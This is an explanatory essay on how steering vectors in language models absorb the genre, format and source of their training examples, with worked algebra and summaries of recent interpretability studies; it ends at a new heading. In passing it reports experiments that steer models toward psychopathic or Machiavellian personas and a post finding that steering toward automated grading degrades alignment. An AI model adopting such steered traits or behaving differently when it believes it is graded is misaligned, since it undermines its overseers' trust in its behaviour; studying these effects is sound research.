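# How steering vectors carry the genre, format and source of the text they came from

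## What steering vectors are and how training text differs by source

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a language model's internal activations while it writes, to make it express a concept or trait such as the Golden Gate Bridge, flattery or honesty. To find the direction, they need texts in which the concept appears, and these texts usually have other features in common. They may all be exam questions, come from one website, or have been written by one chatbot. The vector may therefore make the model reproduce some of these features along with the concept.

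Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) answer this for one small case, antonyms, in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They extracted a vector for the relation "opposite of" from each of three sets of prompts: open-ended word pairs in English, open-ended word pairs in French, and multiple-choice questions in English. They then added each vector in turn to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as it continued a list ending in "salty –". The English vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. With the French vector, the largest gains went to "su" and "dou", the beginnings of French words for sweet. With the multiple-choice vector, the largest gain, 53 points, went to an opening bracket, which is part of the multiple-choice layout. The French result is less surprising than the bracket, because the list already mixed antonyms with English-to-French translations but contained no multiple-choice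 questions.

### Inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds one of them to the end of the text, and repeats the process. The computation runs through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token's position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called an activation, written h. In a typical model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), this list has 4,096 entries.

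Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, which works on one position at a time. Neither overwrites the list. A layer adds its results to what it received:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention-head outputs + perceptron output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every later layer takes the total as input, so if someone adds a vector at layer 12, the layers above process it just as if the model had computed it there. To make their antonym vectors, Opiełka and colleagues took the few attention heads with the most influence on the task, averaged each head's contribution to the residual stream over 50 prompts, and summed the averages.

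A list of 4,096 numbers is also an arrow in 4,096-dimensional space, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. The classic example comes from older work on word vectors, where the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man". It is still unclear why moving an activation along such a direction changes the output so cleanly, as Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*.

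To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. In thousands of dimensions, two random vectors almost always have a cosine similarity close to 0. Opiełka and colleagues built vectors in Llama 3.1 70B for seven relations, including antonyms and synonyms. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 across all the relations. By this measure, an antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts was closer to a synonym vector from multiple-choice prompts than to an antonym vector from open-ended prompts.

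### Making a vector and adding it

The steering operation itself is one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength, and h′ replaces h for the rest of the computation. The vector is usually added at a single layer, either at every token or only at the last one. Zhengxuan Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, puts the extra memory at roughly 0.02% of what a seven-billion-parameter model already uses to keep track of a 4,096-token text.

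Activations differ in size between models and layers, so many researchers state α as a fraction of the typical size. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a paper on turning activations into readable descriptions, uses h + αmv, where v has length 1 and m is the median length of an activation at that layer. At α = 1 the added vector is as long as a typical activation, which is a large push. Too large a push produces broken text, so in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade each steered answer for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. They combined the grades so that failing on any one gives a low overall score. On that benchmark, asking for the concept in the prompt beat every steering method. Steering vectors are still widely used, partly because researchers can test what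 a direction represents by adding it and observing the output.

There are two usual ways to get v. The older and simpler is a difference of means over a contrast set, meaning two groups of texts, one with the concept and one without:

v = (average h over texts with the concept) − (average h over texts without it)

Ideally, everything the two groups have in common cancels, leaving the concept. How well this works depends on the texts, and Bigelow and colleagues describe the usual contrast sets as ad hoc. For *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, wrote 64 pairs of passages for each of 58 concepts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses another common method, in which each pair is a single multiple-choice question, given once with the answer that matches the target behaviour and once with the answer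 that does not. The lettered layout appears in both versions, so it should mostly cancel. But the vector still records how the behaviour shows up at the answer to an exam-like question, and the antonym experiment gives some reason to doubt that this carries over to ordinary prose.

In the contrast set that Wu and colleagues built, the positive and negative examples differ in genre and in which model wrote them, as well as in the concept. Each concept was first assigned to one of three genres: text, code or mathematics. For the positive examples, GPT-4o mini answered instructions from that genre and worked the concept into its answers. For the negative examples, the model to be steered answered instructions from all three genres, 70% text, 15% code and 15% mathematics. The negatives were meant to show that model's unsteered behaviour, and using one set for every concept avoided generating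 a new set for each. But for a mathematical concept, every positive example answers a mathematical instruction and only about 15% of the negatives do. Subtracting the negatives from the positives therefore captures the differences in genre and model along with the concept.

The other way to get v uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few active features chosen from many thousands. Each feature has an input direction, which the SAE uses to measure how active the feature is, and an output direction, which it adds back when it rebuilds the activation. For steering, researchers use the output direction as v. This method doesn't require a contrast set, but someone has to decide what the feature means. The label commonly comes from a language model that is given the feature's top-activating texts, the passages on which the feature is most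 active. If those passages are all the same kind of text, the label may describe their subject but leave out the kind of text.

A probe reads activations instead of changing them. In its simplest form, it multiplies h by a learned direction w and converts the result into a probability that some property is present. Because researchers fit w on labelled texts, a probe can go wrong in the same way as a difference of means. If every text labelled "chemistry" is an exam paper, a probe can score very well by detecting exam papers.

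### How training text divides

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, they train it further on example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks whose answers a program can check, until it behaves like an assistant. Most developers don't publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a full breakdown for one family of models. Of 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, 76.1% came from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from program code and 2.6% from mathematical web pages. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04%.

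Each of these is a subcorpus, a part of the training data with a common source or type, and "web pages" contains many subcorpora. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) sorted a large English web collection with an automatic classifier. They counted about 404 billion tokens of news, 314 billion of discussion forums, 100 billion of recipes and instructions, and 20 billion of song lyrics and poems. They then trained a separate model on each kind of text. The model trained on instructions did well at physical reasoning but scored barely above chance on tests of world knowledge, while the one trained on narrative did better on social situations and poorly on science. At 1.7 billion parameters, these models are far smaller than the largest in current use, but they show that a subcorpus affects what a model can do as well as how it sounds.

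Four properties of a text are easy to run together. Topic is what it is about. Register is the wording and tone typical of a kind of text. (Linguists often use the word more broadly, as Myntti and colleagues do, for the kind of text itself.) Format is the visible layout, and source is where the text came from. An exam paper and a forum thread can share the first and differ in the rest:

| | Exam paper | Forum thread |
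|---|---|---|
| Topic | Photosynthesis | Photosynthesis |
| Register | Impersonal and exact: "Which of the following best describes…" | Conversational: "I think you're mixing up two things" |
| Format | Numbered questions with lettered options | A question followed by replies |
| Source | An examination board | A question-and-answer website |

In real training data, too, a text's format may not match its source. For a later phase of Olmo 3's training, Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite posts and comments from academic sections of Reddit as multiple-choice questions, producing 5.9 billion tokens. The resulting text is formatted like an exam but comes indirectly from a forum. A model steered towards "exam" with a vector made from such text might produce lettered options without drawing on anything written by an examination board.

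*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) labels a web corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and by format, with 24 categories of each. Its format categories cover style, purpose and venue, so they combine register, layout and source. Topic and format were only weakly related, scoring about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means that topic tells nothing about format and 1 means that it determines it, though a few pairs, such as software development and technical documentation, do go together. The low average is mildly reassuring, since it means that a model meets most broad subjects in many kinds of text. But a steering vector usually targets something far narrower than "Science & Technology", and a narrow concept can appear almost entirely in one kind of document even when its parent topic is spread over twenty. The problem is also hard to detect automatically. When an algorithm grouped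 the pages by similarity, the groups followed topic (0.46 on the same scale) much more closely than format (0.13).

### Three possible origins

A provenance confound is a pattern in the source text that a steering vector carries along with its intended concept. It can arise in pretraining, in the contrast set or in post-training.

In pretraining, a concept may appear so often in one kind of text that the model's representations of the two overlap. Choosing examples carefully would then not be enough to separate them. Overlap can also come from how someone picked or generated the examples in the contrast set, and different examples would then have given a different vector. In the antonym result, all three vectors came from the same finished model, so only the prompts can explain why they differ. In post-training, developers reward particular behaviour in particular settings, and the model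 may come to link the two. If it learned most of its mathematics from tasks that a program marks right or wrong, a vector for mathematics might also include some test-taking habits.

These are worth keeping apart mainly for practical reasons. Rewriting the examples and recomputing the vector can fix a confound in the contrast set, but may not remove an association the model learned in pretraining. They also require different evidence, since anyone can read a contrast set, but checking a claim about pretraining requires access to the training data, and checking a claim about post-training requires at least the model from before and after it. A single result often fits more than one account. The LessWrong post *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* describes a vector built from prompts in which the grader was either a script or a person. One reader objected that the contrast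 set also varied what the grader would reward. Another suspected that post-training had taught the model to associate the word "human" with good behaviour.

Comparing a model before and after post-training helps isolate the last of these origins, but the content of the two stages now overlaps. Ettinger and colleagues added example instructions and worked reasoning to Olmo 3's earlier training to prepare the model for post-training. They left out the special markers that divide a chat into turns because, in trials, models that had seen the markers wrote them into their answers, and the score on one test of school mathematics fell from 49 to 0. So a model may have learned a good deal about how an assistant's text looks before any post-training.

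## How a steering vector absorbs the style of its examples

A difference of means captures every average difference between the two halves of a contrast set, which may include more than the intended concept. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation. If the prompts for an "age" vector contrast a young woman with an old man, the vector changes the person's gender along with their age. Exam layout, formal wording or the habits of a particular chatbot can get into a text-steering vector in the same way, and simple algebra shows how much of each the vector contains.

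### The difference of means, term by term

Suppose that every attribute of a text shifts the activation by a fixed amount in a fixed direction. The activation for a text x is then a sum:

h(x) = b + a(x)c + z₁(x)g₁ + z₂(x)g₂ + … + noise

Here b is common to all texts. The number a(x) is 1 if the text contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and the vector c is the concept's effect. Each z is 1 if the text has some other attribute, such as exam layout, and 0 if it doesn't, and the matching g is that attribute's effect.

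Averaging over a group of texts turns each of these ones and zeros into a frequency. If attribute k appears in a fraction pₖ⁺ of the positive texts and a fraction pₖ⁻ of the negative texts, subtracting the two averages gives:

v = c + (p₁⁺ − p₁⁻)g₁ + (p₂⁺ − p₂⁻)g₂ + …

An attribute therefore contributes to the vector in proportion to both its effect on the activations and the difference in its frequency between the two halves. An attribute that appears equally often in both halves contributes nothing, however strong its effect. Statisticians call the extra terms omitted-variable bias. The same problem occurs in research on image classifiers, where *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the resulting direction as a superposition of the intended concept and the confounding one.

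*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes that for a contrast set of matched pairs, v is also the average of the differences within the pairs. But the pairing doesn't affect v, because shuffling the texts within each half would give exactly the same vector. Pairs help because someone who writes texts in pairs tends to equalise the frequencies without having to count them.

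Now take some numbers. Let the concept's effect have length 1 and let exam format have an effect of length 2, in a perpendicular direction f of length 1. Suppose that 90% of the positive texts are exams, and 10% of the negative ones. The gap is 0.8, so the format contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6:

v = c + 1.6f

The squared length of this vector is 1 + 2.56 = 3.56. Its cosine similarity is 1/√3.56, or 0.53, with the concept and 0.85 with the format. Only 28% of its squared length comes from the concept. If exams made up the same share of both halves, the format term would be zero and v would equal c. The table gives some intermediate cases with the same effect sizes.

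| Exams among positive / negative texts | Vector | Cosine with the concept | Concept's share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | c | 1.00 | 100% |
| 60% / 40% | c + 0.4f | 0.93 | 86% |
| 70% / 30% | c + 0.8f | 0.78 | 61% |
| 80% / 20% | c + 1.2f | 0.64 | 41% |
| 90% / 10% | c + 1.6f | 0.53 | 28% |
| 100% / 0% | c + 2f | 0.45 | 20% |

Small imbalances in a contrast set do little damage. Raising the steering strength doesn't correct large ones, because it scales the concept and format parts of the vector equally. In the 90/10 case, steering strongly enough to add the full concept effect also adds 1.6 units of exam format.

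AXBENCH's contrast set, which has mixed negatives, is a real example with known frequencies. The gap in genre is about 0.85 for a mathematical concept but only 0.30 for an ordinary text concept, because most of the negatives are also text. If genre had twice the effect of the concept, the vector's cosine with the concept would be about 0.51 for mathematics and 0.86 for text. These cosines are only illustrations because nobody has measured that ratio, but the formula predicts that vectors for mathematical and coding concepts will pick up more genre than vectors for text concepts.

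Adding more examples doesn't solve the problem either, because it reduces the noise but not the frequency gap. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors from 150 pairs mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors from 500 pairs of the same kind. This helps in deciding how much data to collect, but a vector can converge just as closely on the concept plus the exam format as on the concept alone.

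The gap between the two sets of examples can be close to 1, meaning that a feature appears in almost all of one set and almost none of the other. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) tested whether a small Llama model could tell if one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model answered "entailment" almost every time. They computed a vector by subtracting the average activation on failures from the average on successes, but success was almost perfectly tied to which label the model gave. As a result, the vector mostly captured a preference for a label rather than an improvement in the model's logic. Adding it only to questions whose right answer was "contradiction" raised accuracy from zero to 100%, but adding it to entailment questions that the model already answered correctly lowered accuracy from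 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now reported contradictions that weren't there.

### When the effects do not add up

The derivation assumes that effects add and that no attribute changes the effect of another. The second condition can easily fail. A concept such as "uncertainty" might look different to the model in an exam question, where it concerns which option is right, and in a diary. To allow for this, add a vector i that appears only when a text has both the concept and the exam format. The 90/10 vector becomes:

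v = c + 1.6f + 0.9i

The weight on i is the share of exams among the positive texts. If exams make up 50% of both the positive and the negative texts, f cancels but 0.5i remains. If every text is an exam, f also cancels, but v is c + i, the concept as it appears in exams. This vector might do well on more exam questions and poorly on a diary, even though its contrast set was balanced.

Some results suggest that the simple sum is only an approximation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven prompt formats for each of 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. The formats varied in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or five examples. If the formats had cancelled, the seven vectors for a behaviour should have been nearly parallel, but their average cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Interaction between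 format and behaviour could explain this, but there are other possible reasons. The instructions and examples differed between the positive and negative prompts, which added differences of their own, and some vectors came from the answer token while others came from the token before it. The vectors still worked about equally well on average when tested on one standard format. They agreed much less on individual questions, and for some pairs of formats, one tended to succeed where the other failed.

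Under the simple sum, and without noise, the difference within every matched pair would be c. In the same experiments, a typical single difference was about twice as long as the averaged difference for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. Much of each difference pointed in other directions and cancelled in the averaging. For about a third of all test questions, steering made the intended answer less likely. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, had already warned that spurious biases can account for a substantial part of a vector's effect, and that models probably don't represent every concept as a single direction. The formula seems more reliable for predicting which attributes will contaminate a vector than for predicting how much they will.

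### Two hundred mathematical concepts

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) is the largest direct study of such a shared component. Gangloff built vectors for 201 mathematical concepts. About half were structures such as groups, rings and trees, and the rest included proof techniques, theorems and particular objects. For each concept, a Llama model wrote up to 90 short texts that used it. The texts varied in subfield and difficulty and came in three registers: textbook exposition, competition solution and step-by-step tutorial. Gangloff recorded the activation at the last token of each text, mainly in two DeepSeek models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, that were trained to reason at length.

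Every concept had the same planned mix of registers. According to the formula, register should therefore hardly distinguish one concept from another, but any difference between this mix and the baseline texts should affect every vector in the same way. Gangloff tested five ways of building the vectors on 136 of the concepts. With the most common method in steering research, which subtracts the average over a single baseline corpus, the mean cosine similarity between the vectors of different concepts was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model and the baseline.

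A cosine of 0.73 is very high for directions that are supposed to represent different concepts. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, the vectors' own parts are all the same length, and all of these parts are perpendicular. The cosine between two vectors then equals the shared part's fraction of the squared length, so a cosine of 0.73 would mean that 73% of a typical vector's squared length comes from a part common to all the concepts. In the worked example, two different concepts with the same 1.6f would have a cosine of 0.72, which happens to be nearly the same.

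The results for the smaller model show how this affects the vectors' usefulness. The last two columns give the average score of one concept's texts on another concept's vector, on a scale where the other concept's own texts score 1. A "parent" is a more general structure. For example, "group" is a parent of "abelian group" because every abelian group is a group.

| How the vector was built | Mean cosine between concepts | Score on a parent | Score on an unrelated structure |
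|---|---|---|---|
| Minus non-mathematical texts | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Minus general mathematical texts | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| The same, with a "mathematics" direction removed | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| The same as the second row, with the ten main directions of variation removed | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Minus the average over all concepts | 0.00 | 0.76 | −0.03 |

As expected, vectors built against texts on cooking, law and history share a large mathematics component. But vectors built against general mathematics have almost as much in common, and removing a direction for mathematics only lowers the cosine to 0.63. The concept texts must have shared something else that the general mathematical texts had less of.

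Gangloff steered with the shared component to find out what it might be. At a strength of 1.3 times the typical activation, vectors built against general mathematics produced text in which 94% of the words were connectives, such as "So", "Therefore", "Then" and "Let". Random directions of the same size did not do this, and neither did the mathematics direction. In one example, the model was explaining why every nonzero quaternion (a kind of four-part number) has an inverse. The vector for "ring" turned the explanation into a run of "So", "Let", "Then" and "Multiplying", while a random direction produced repetitions of "reciprocal" mixed with brackets. Gangloff also estimated which words the shared component makes more likely. In the smaller model, these were "Moreover" and "Furthermore" in an early layer and "So", "Thus" and "Hence" near the output. In the larger model, the estimate gave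 "Therefore". These words link the steps of a derivation, so the shared component, which was present in vectors for rings, trees and probability spaces, looks like the register of mathematical derivation.

This is mainly evidence about the contrast set, one of the three possible origins. Gangloff kept the model and the concept texts the same, and changing only what was subtracted removed the shared component. The high cosines also appear in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model from which DeepSeek made the smaller reasoning model, so they don't depend on the later reasoning training. However, Gangloff measured the connectives only in the reasoning models, which learned to write long derivations, and that training may have made this register easier to trigger.

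The connectives are weaker evidence about ordinary steering. At a strength of 1.3 the output is no longer language in any useful sense, and a model that has broken down may repeat words that it wouldn't otherwise overuse. Gangloff also saw repeated connectives, although without counting them, at high strength with vectors from which the shared component had been removed, so that component can't be the whole explanation. At a strength of 0.55, where the text was still mostly readable, the language model that compared steered with unsteered texts described between 11% and 23% of the comparisons in terms such as "more conversational, less structured", up from about 5%. It did so whether Gangloff had added the vector or subtracted it. A real push towards derivation should have made the text more formal in one case and less formal in the other, so this looks more like the effect of disturbing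 the model at all.

### Centering

The last row of the table is centering. Instead of a separate baseline, Gangloff subtracted the average over all the concepts:

v for a concept = (average h over its texts) − (average of these averages over all concepts)

In the formula, the gap for each attribute is now the difference between its frequency in this concept's texts and its mean frequency across all the concepts. Whatever every concept's texts have in common cancels out, including features nobody thought to name. Similarly, *Contrastive Projection* (2026) recommends averaging over several baselines when comparing two items, so that unwanted differences cancel out.

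Centered vectors add up to zero, so their average cosine similarity must be close to zero whatever they contain. The mean cosine of zero therefore doesn't by itself show that centering worked. The scores are better evidence, because with centering a text about abelian groups still scores fairly high on "group" but no longer scores high on an unrelated structure. The vectors also became somewhat better at picking out texts about their own concept. The probability that a random text about the concept scored higher than a random text about another concept was 0.75 with centering and 0.67 with the general mathematical baseline.

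Centering can't remove a feature that is peculiar to one concept's texts. If the texts about probability are all exam questions and those about the other concepts are not, subtracting the average leaves nearly all of the exam format in the probability vector. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested this on ten concepts from AXBENCH. They sorted the instructions into five topics and built the vectors twice, once with the natural mix of topics and once with about 90% of the examples from a single topic. Even after centering, the vectors built mostly from one topic had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. Their steering score was 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, 46% lower than the 0.565 for the natural mix. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, which makes it fairly clear that the topic component caused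 the loss. However, this fix required knowing the topic of every example. Because the score combines several grades, it also doesn't show whether the steered answers drifted towards the unwanted topic or just became worse.

Centering still seems worth doing. In the larger tests by Xenos and colleagues, centered vectors steered better than ordinary differences of means in all three models. However, the results of centering depend on which other concepts go into the average, and it works best when the texts for those concepts share the same unwanted features. Crossed designs and the other corrections deal with confounds specific to a single concept.

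### Reading a concept and writing it

Gangloff also shows why what a vector contains may differ from what it does to the output. A direction can be good for detecting a concept, meaning that texts about the concept score high on it, yet barely make the model write about the concept.

The mathematical vectors have limits even when they are used only to detect what a text is about. Counting the text's words and word pairs works better, scoring 0.98 on the measure where the centered vectors scored 0.75. The vectors reflect how closely two structures are related but not which of them includes the other. Texts about S₃, the standard first example of a group that is not abelian, score higher on the "abelian group" vector than texts about the integers, which do form an abelian group. A probe on the larger model's activations separated true statements of membership from near misses almost perfectly,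 so the information is present in the model. The vectors also captured much of it when Gangloff built them from short questions about particular objects and read the activation at the object's name. What a vector captures therefore depends on the choice of texts, the token position and the baseline, even when its label stays the same.

To study writing, Gangloff estimated a "writing vector" for the name of each concept, which is the direction that most increases the model's score for that word. The estimate uses a matrix that approximates how a small change at one layer carries through to the end of the computation, averaged over ordinary news articles. For a given strength, the push that a steering vector v gives to a word is then roughly proportional to its cosine with that word's writing vector w:

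push towards the word ≈ α × cos(v, w)

For the mathematical concepts, the median cosine was 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one, about the same size as for unrelated directions. A concept vector would need to be 50 to 100 times as strong as the writing vector to have the same effect on the name, and the text becomes incoherent long before that. For 48 emotions, with vectors built in the same way, the average cosines were 0.06 and 0.09, which are still small but make a clear difference. When tokens were ranked by how much their probability rose in the larger model, adding an emotion vector typically put the emotion's name between 20th and 40th. For technical mathematical terms, the typical rank was between 16,000th and 29,000th.

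Steered text shows the same gap. At a strength of 0.3 in the larger model, 48 of 53 mathematical vectors moved the model's activations towards their own concept when it reread its steered text, but the words hardly changed. To check that the comparison model could detect a real change, Gangloff inserted a single sentence about the concept, without its name, into some unsteered texts. The comparison model detected the inserted sentence but not steering that had moved the activations further. Steering did affect the words where the concept was already relevant. In texts about a narrower structure, adding the parent structure's vector raised the frequency of the parent's name from 0.51 to about 0.7 occurrences per 100 words.

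In the worked example, the vector c + 1.6f is 72% exam format by squared length, but exam format may account for a different share of its effect on the output. The effect on each word depends on how well c and f line up with that word's writing vector. If f only helps the model recognise exams, steering might produce no lettered options. If f strongly affects which words the model writes and c barely does, the output might be nearly all format. So a high cosine with an unwanted direction is a reason to test the output, though side effects are possible even when the cosine is low.

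Some confounds clearly do reach the output. Yuan and Vlachos found one in the answer label, which they had added near the end of the computation, where a push towards a particular word has few layers left to pass through. Another is the opening bracket in the antonym experiment, where Opiełka and colleagues had not subtracted a negative half, so nothing cancelled the multiple-choice layout. Both confounds consist of a particular token at a particular place, which is about the easiest thing for a vector to produce.

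Gangloff suggests a reason why steering vectors express emotions in a model's output better than they express mathematical concepts. A vector taken from the end of a text can express only what distinguishes the words likely to come next. In emotional texts, the tone affects nearly all of these words, while in mathematical texts the next word is often a connective that would be the same whether the text was about rings or trees. Nobody has tested this explanation yet. If it is right, steering may bring out the register of a contrast set more easily than its subject matter, and a vector could express the style of its examples without expressing the intended concept, even if it carries that concept.

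## Why raising one concept can bring in a whole genre

Exam format can get into a steering vector through its contrast set, but even a vector that contained only its concept might make a model write exam papers. Some concepts appear mostly in one kind of text. A model that has learned this may treat a rise in such a concept as a sign that it is writing that kind of text, and so add the usual layout and register.

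In this explanation, a language model behaves as if it were inferring what kind of document it is in. The next word of a page is easier to predict if you know whether the page is a recipe, a forum thread or an exam, and the words so far are evidence about that. In Bayesian terms, the model starts with a prior, which is a probability for each kind of document before any text, and updates it on the text. Steering acts like a change in the prior. "Belief" in this literature means a probability that fits the model's behaviour, and the argument doesn't depend on whether models believe things in any fuller sense.

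### Predicting text by inferring the document

The idea comes from research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most likely continuation is "Polish". Such lists are rare in ordinary text, but biographies are common, and they often go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that has learned to recognise biographies can use the same knowledge to complete the list.

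In their theory, every document has a hidden variable, which they call a concept, that governs how its words follow one another. The model's prediction is an average over the possible concepts:

p(next words | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(next words | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Each example in the prompt makes the concepts that fit it more likely. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept eventually becomes the most likely, provided the examples carry enough information to outweigh the unnatural jumps between them.

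They also trained small models on an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents generated from five concepts. The models learned to use examples in a prompt, but not when all the training documents came from a single concept, when the token order was random, or when the prompt came from a concept missing from the training data. So it seems to matter that documents differ in kind and that each one stays consistent throughout.

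The concepts described in a Stanford AI Lab blog post are broader than those people usually steer towards. They include a distribution of words, relations between them and a format, such as "the way that news articles are written". A page of frequently asked questions alternates between questions and answers, so its layout helps predict what comes next. The post also describes an experiment on 12 models, in which replacing the correct answers in a prompt's examples with random ones hardly reduced accuracy. But replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences, or the answer labels with random English words, lowered it by up to 16 percentage points. The models apparently used the examples mainly to recognise the kind of task.

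It is less clear how closely models follow Bayes' rule. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) lists several later versions of the theory with weaker assumptions. Panwar et al. (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained models on simple mathematical functions. The larger models matched the Bayesian prediction where it could be calculated, but the models departed from it when generalising to new kinds of function. For steering, though, it would be enough if outputs changed roughly as the rule predicts.

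### Steering as a change in the prior

Bigelow and colleagues extended this account to steering in a paper first posted in November 2025 and revised in March 2026. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because Bayes' rule then becomes a sum:

log-odds after reading = log-odds before reading + evidence from the text

Suppose that the model's log-odds for a concept depend linearly on its activation, as w · h plus a constant. Steering replaces h with h + αv and so adds α(w · v). This extra amount is the same for every text. Evidence varies with the text, so Bigelow and colleagues attribute the constant shift to the prior. With N examples of the concept in the prompt, their full formula is:

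log-odds of the concept = b + aα + γN^(1−k)

Here b is the starting log-odds and a measures how sensitive the model is to the vector. The numbers γ and k determine how quickly examples add up, with k making each one count for less than the one before. (The paper writes m for the steering strength and α for what is k here.)

One prediction is that the probability of the concept follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, as steering strength increases. Adding 1 to the log-odds moves a probability from 1% to 2.7%, from 50% to 73%, or from 99% to 99.6%, so the same increase in strength changes the probability most when it is near 50%. Another prediction is that the effects of steering and examples add together, so a model steered towards a trait should need fewer examples before it adopts the trait. The formula gives the number of examples at which the trait becomes more likely than not.

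The test used five persona datasets: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each has 1,000 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The persona would answer "Yes" to half and "No" to the other half. The prompt contained between 0 and 128 earlier questions, all answered as the persona would. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, steered at layer 12 with a difference-of-means vector.

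For each dataset, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula's four numbers to 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths. Their predictions for strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual behaviour, averaged over the five datasets. The correlation was also 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. For traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87.

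A correlation of 0.98 is impressive for such a simple formula, although many of the averages were close to 1, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Predicting how many examples are needed to shift the model into the persona is a harder test, and the correlation was still 0.97 for the main model and 0.91 for Qwen.

The formula describes only averages across questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures the shift for each question as the change in the gap between the two answers' scores. With only two possible answers, that gap is the log-odds. If the shift were constant, steering could never lower the intended answer's log-odds, but it often did. The formula also fails at high steering strengths, where the answers in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments drifted towards an even split between "Yes" and "No".

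The prior in the formula is that of the finished model. All four models had gone through post-training, which suppresses personas such as psychopathy. A low b therefore reflects both pretraining and post-training, and the fit can't separate their contributions.

### From a concept to a kind of document

Bigelow and colleagues tested a concept against everything that is not that concept. Their study did not include exam papers or encyclopedias, so extending the result to document types is an inference.

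Suppose that a model expects exam text with probability 0.05, forum text with 0.35 and encyclopedia text with 0.60. Some concept appears in 80% of exam text, 5% of forum text and 1% of encyclopedia text. Its overall probability is then:

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.0635

Now steer so that the concept's log-odds rise by 3, which multiplies its odds by about 20. The concept's probability goes from 6% to 58%. If steering changes nothing else, the mix of documents among texts with the concept stays the same, and so does the mix among texts without it. The new share of exams is a weighted average of the two:

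0.58 × 0.63 + 0.42 × 0.01 = 0.37

| | Exam | Forum | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before steering | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Share among texts with the concept | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| Share among texts without it | 1% | 36% | 63% |
| Share after steering | 37% | 31% | 32% |

Exam text has gone from the least likely kind of text to the most likely. If lettered options appear in 70% of exam text and 1% of everything else, the probability of seeing them rises from about 4% to 26%, even though the vector itself doesn't represent lettered options.

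The effect is larger when the concept is spread more unevenly across the kinds of text. Steering towards a concept that appeared equally often in all three would leave their shares at 5%, 35% and 60%, however strong the steering. Steering towards a broad topic such as science, which appears in many kinds of text, should therefore shift the genre less than steering towards a term found mainly in chemistry exams.

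A chat model's prompt contains markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and these are strong evidence that the document is a conversation with an assistant. If this account is right, the same vector should produce less exam layout in a chat model prompted with these markers than in a model that has only been pretrained, where more kinds of document are still plausible.

### Spillover between related concepts

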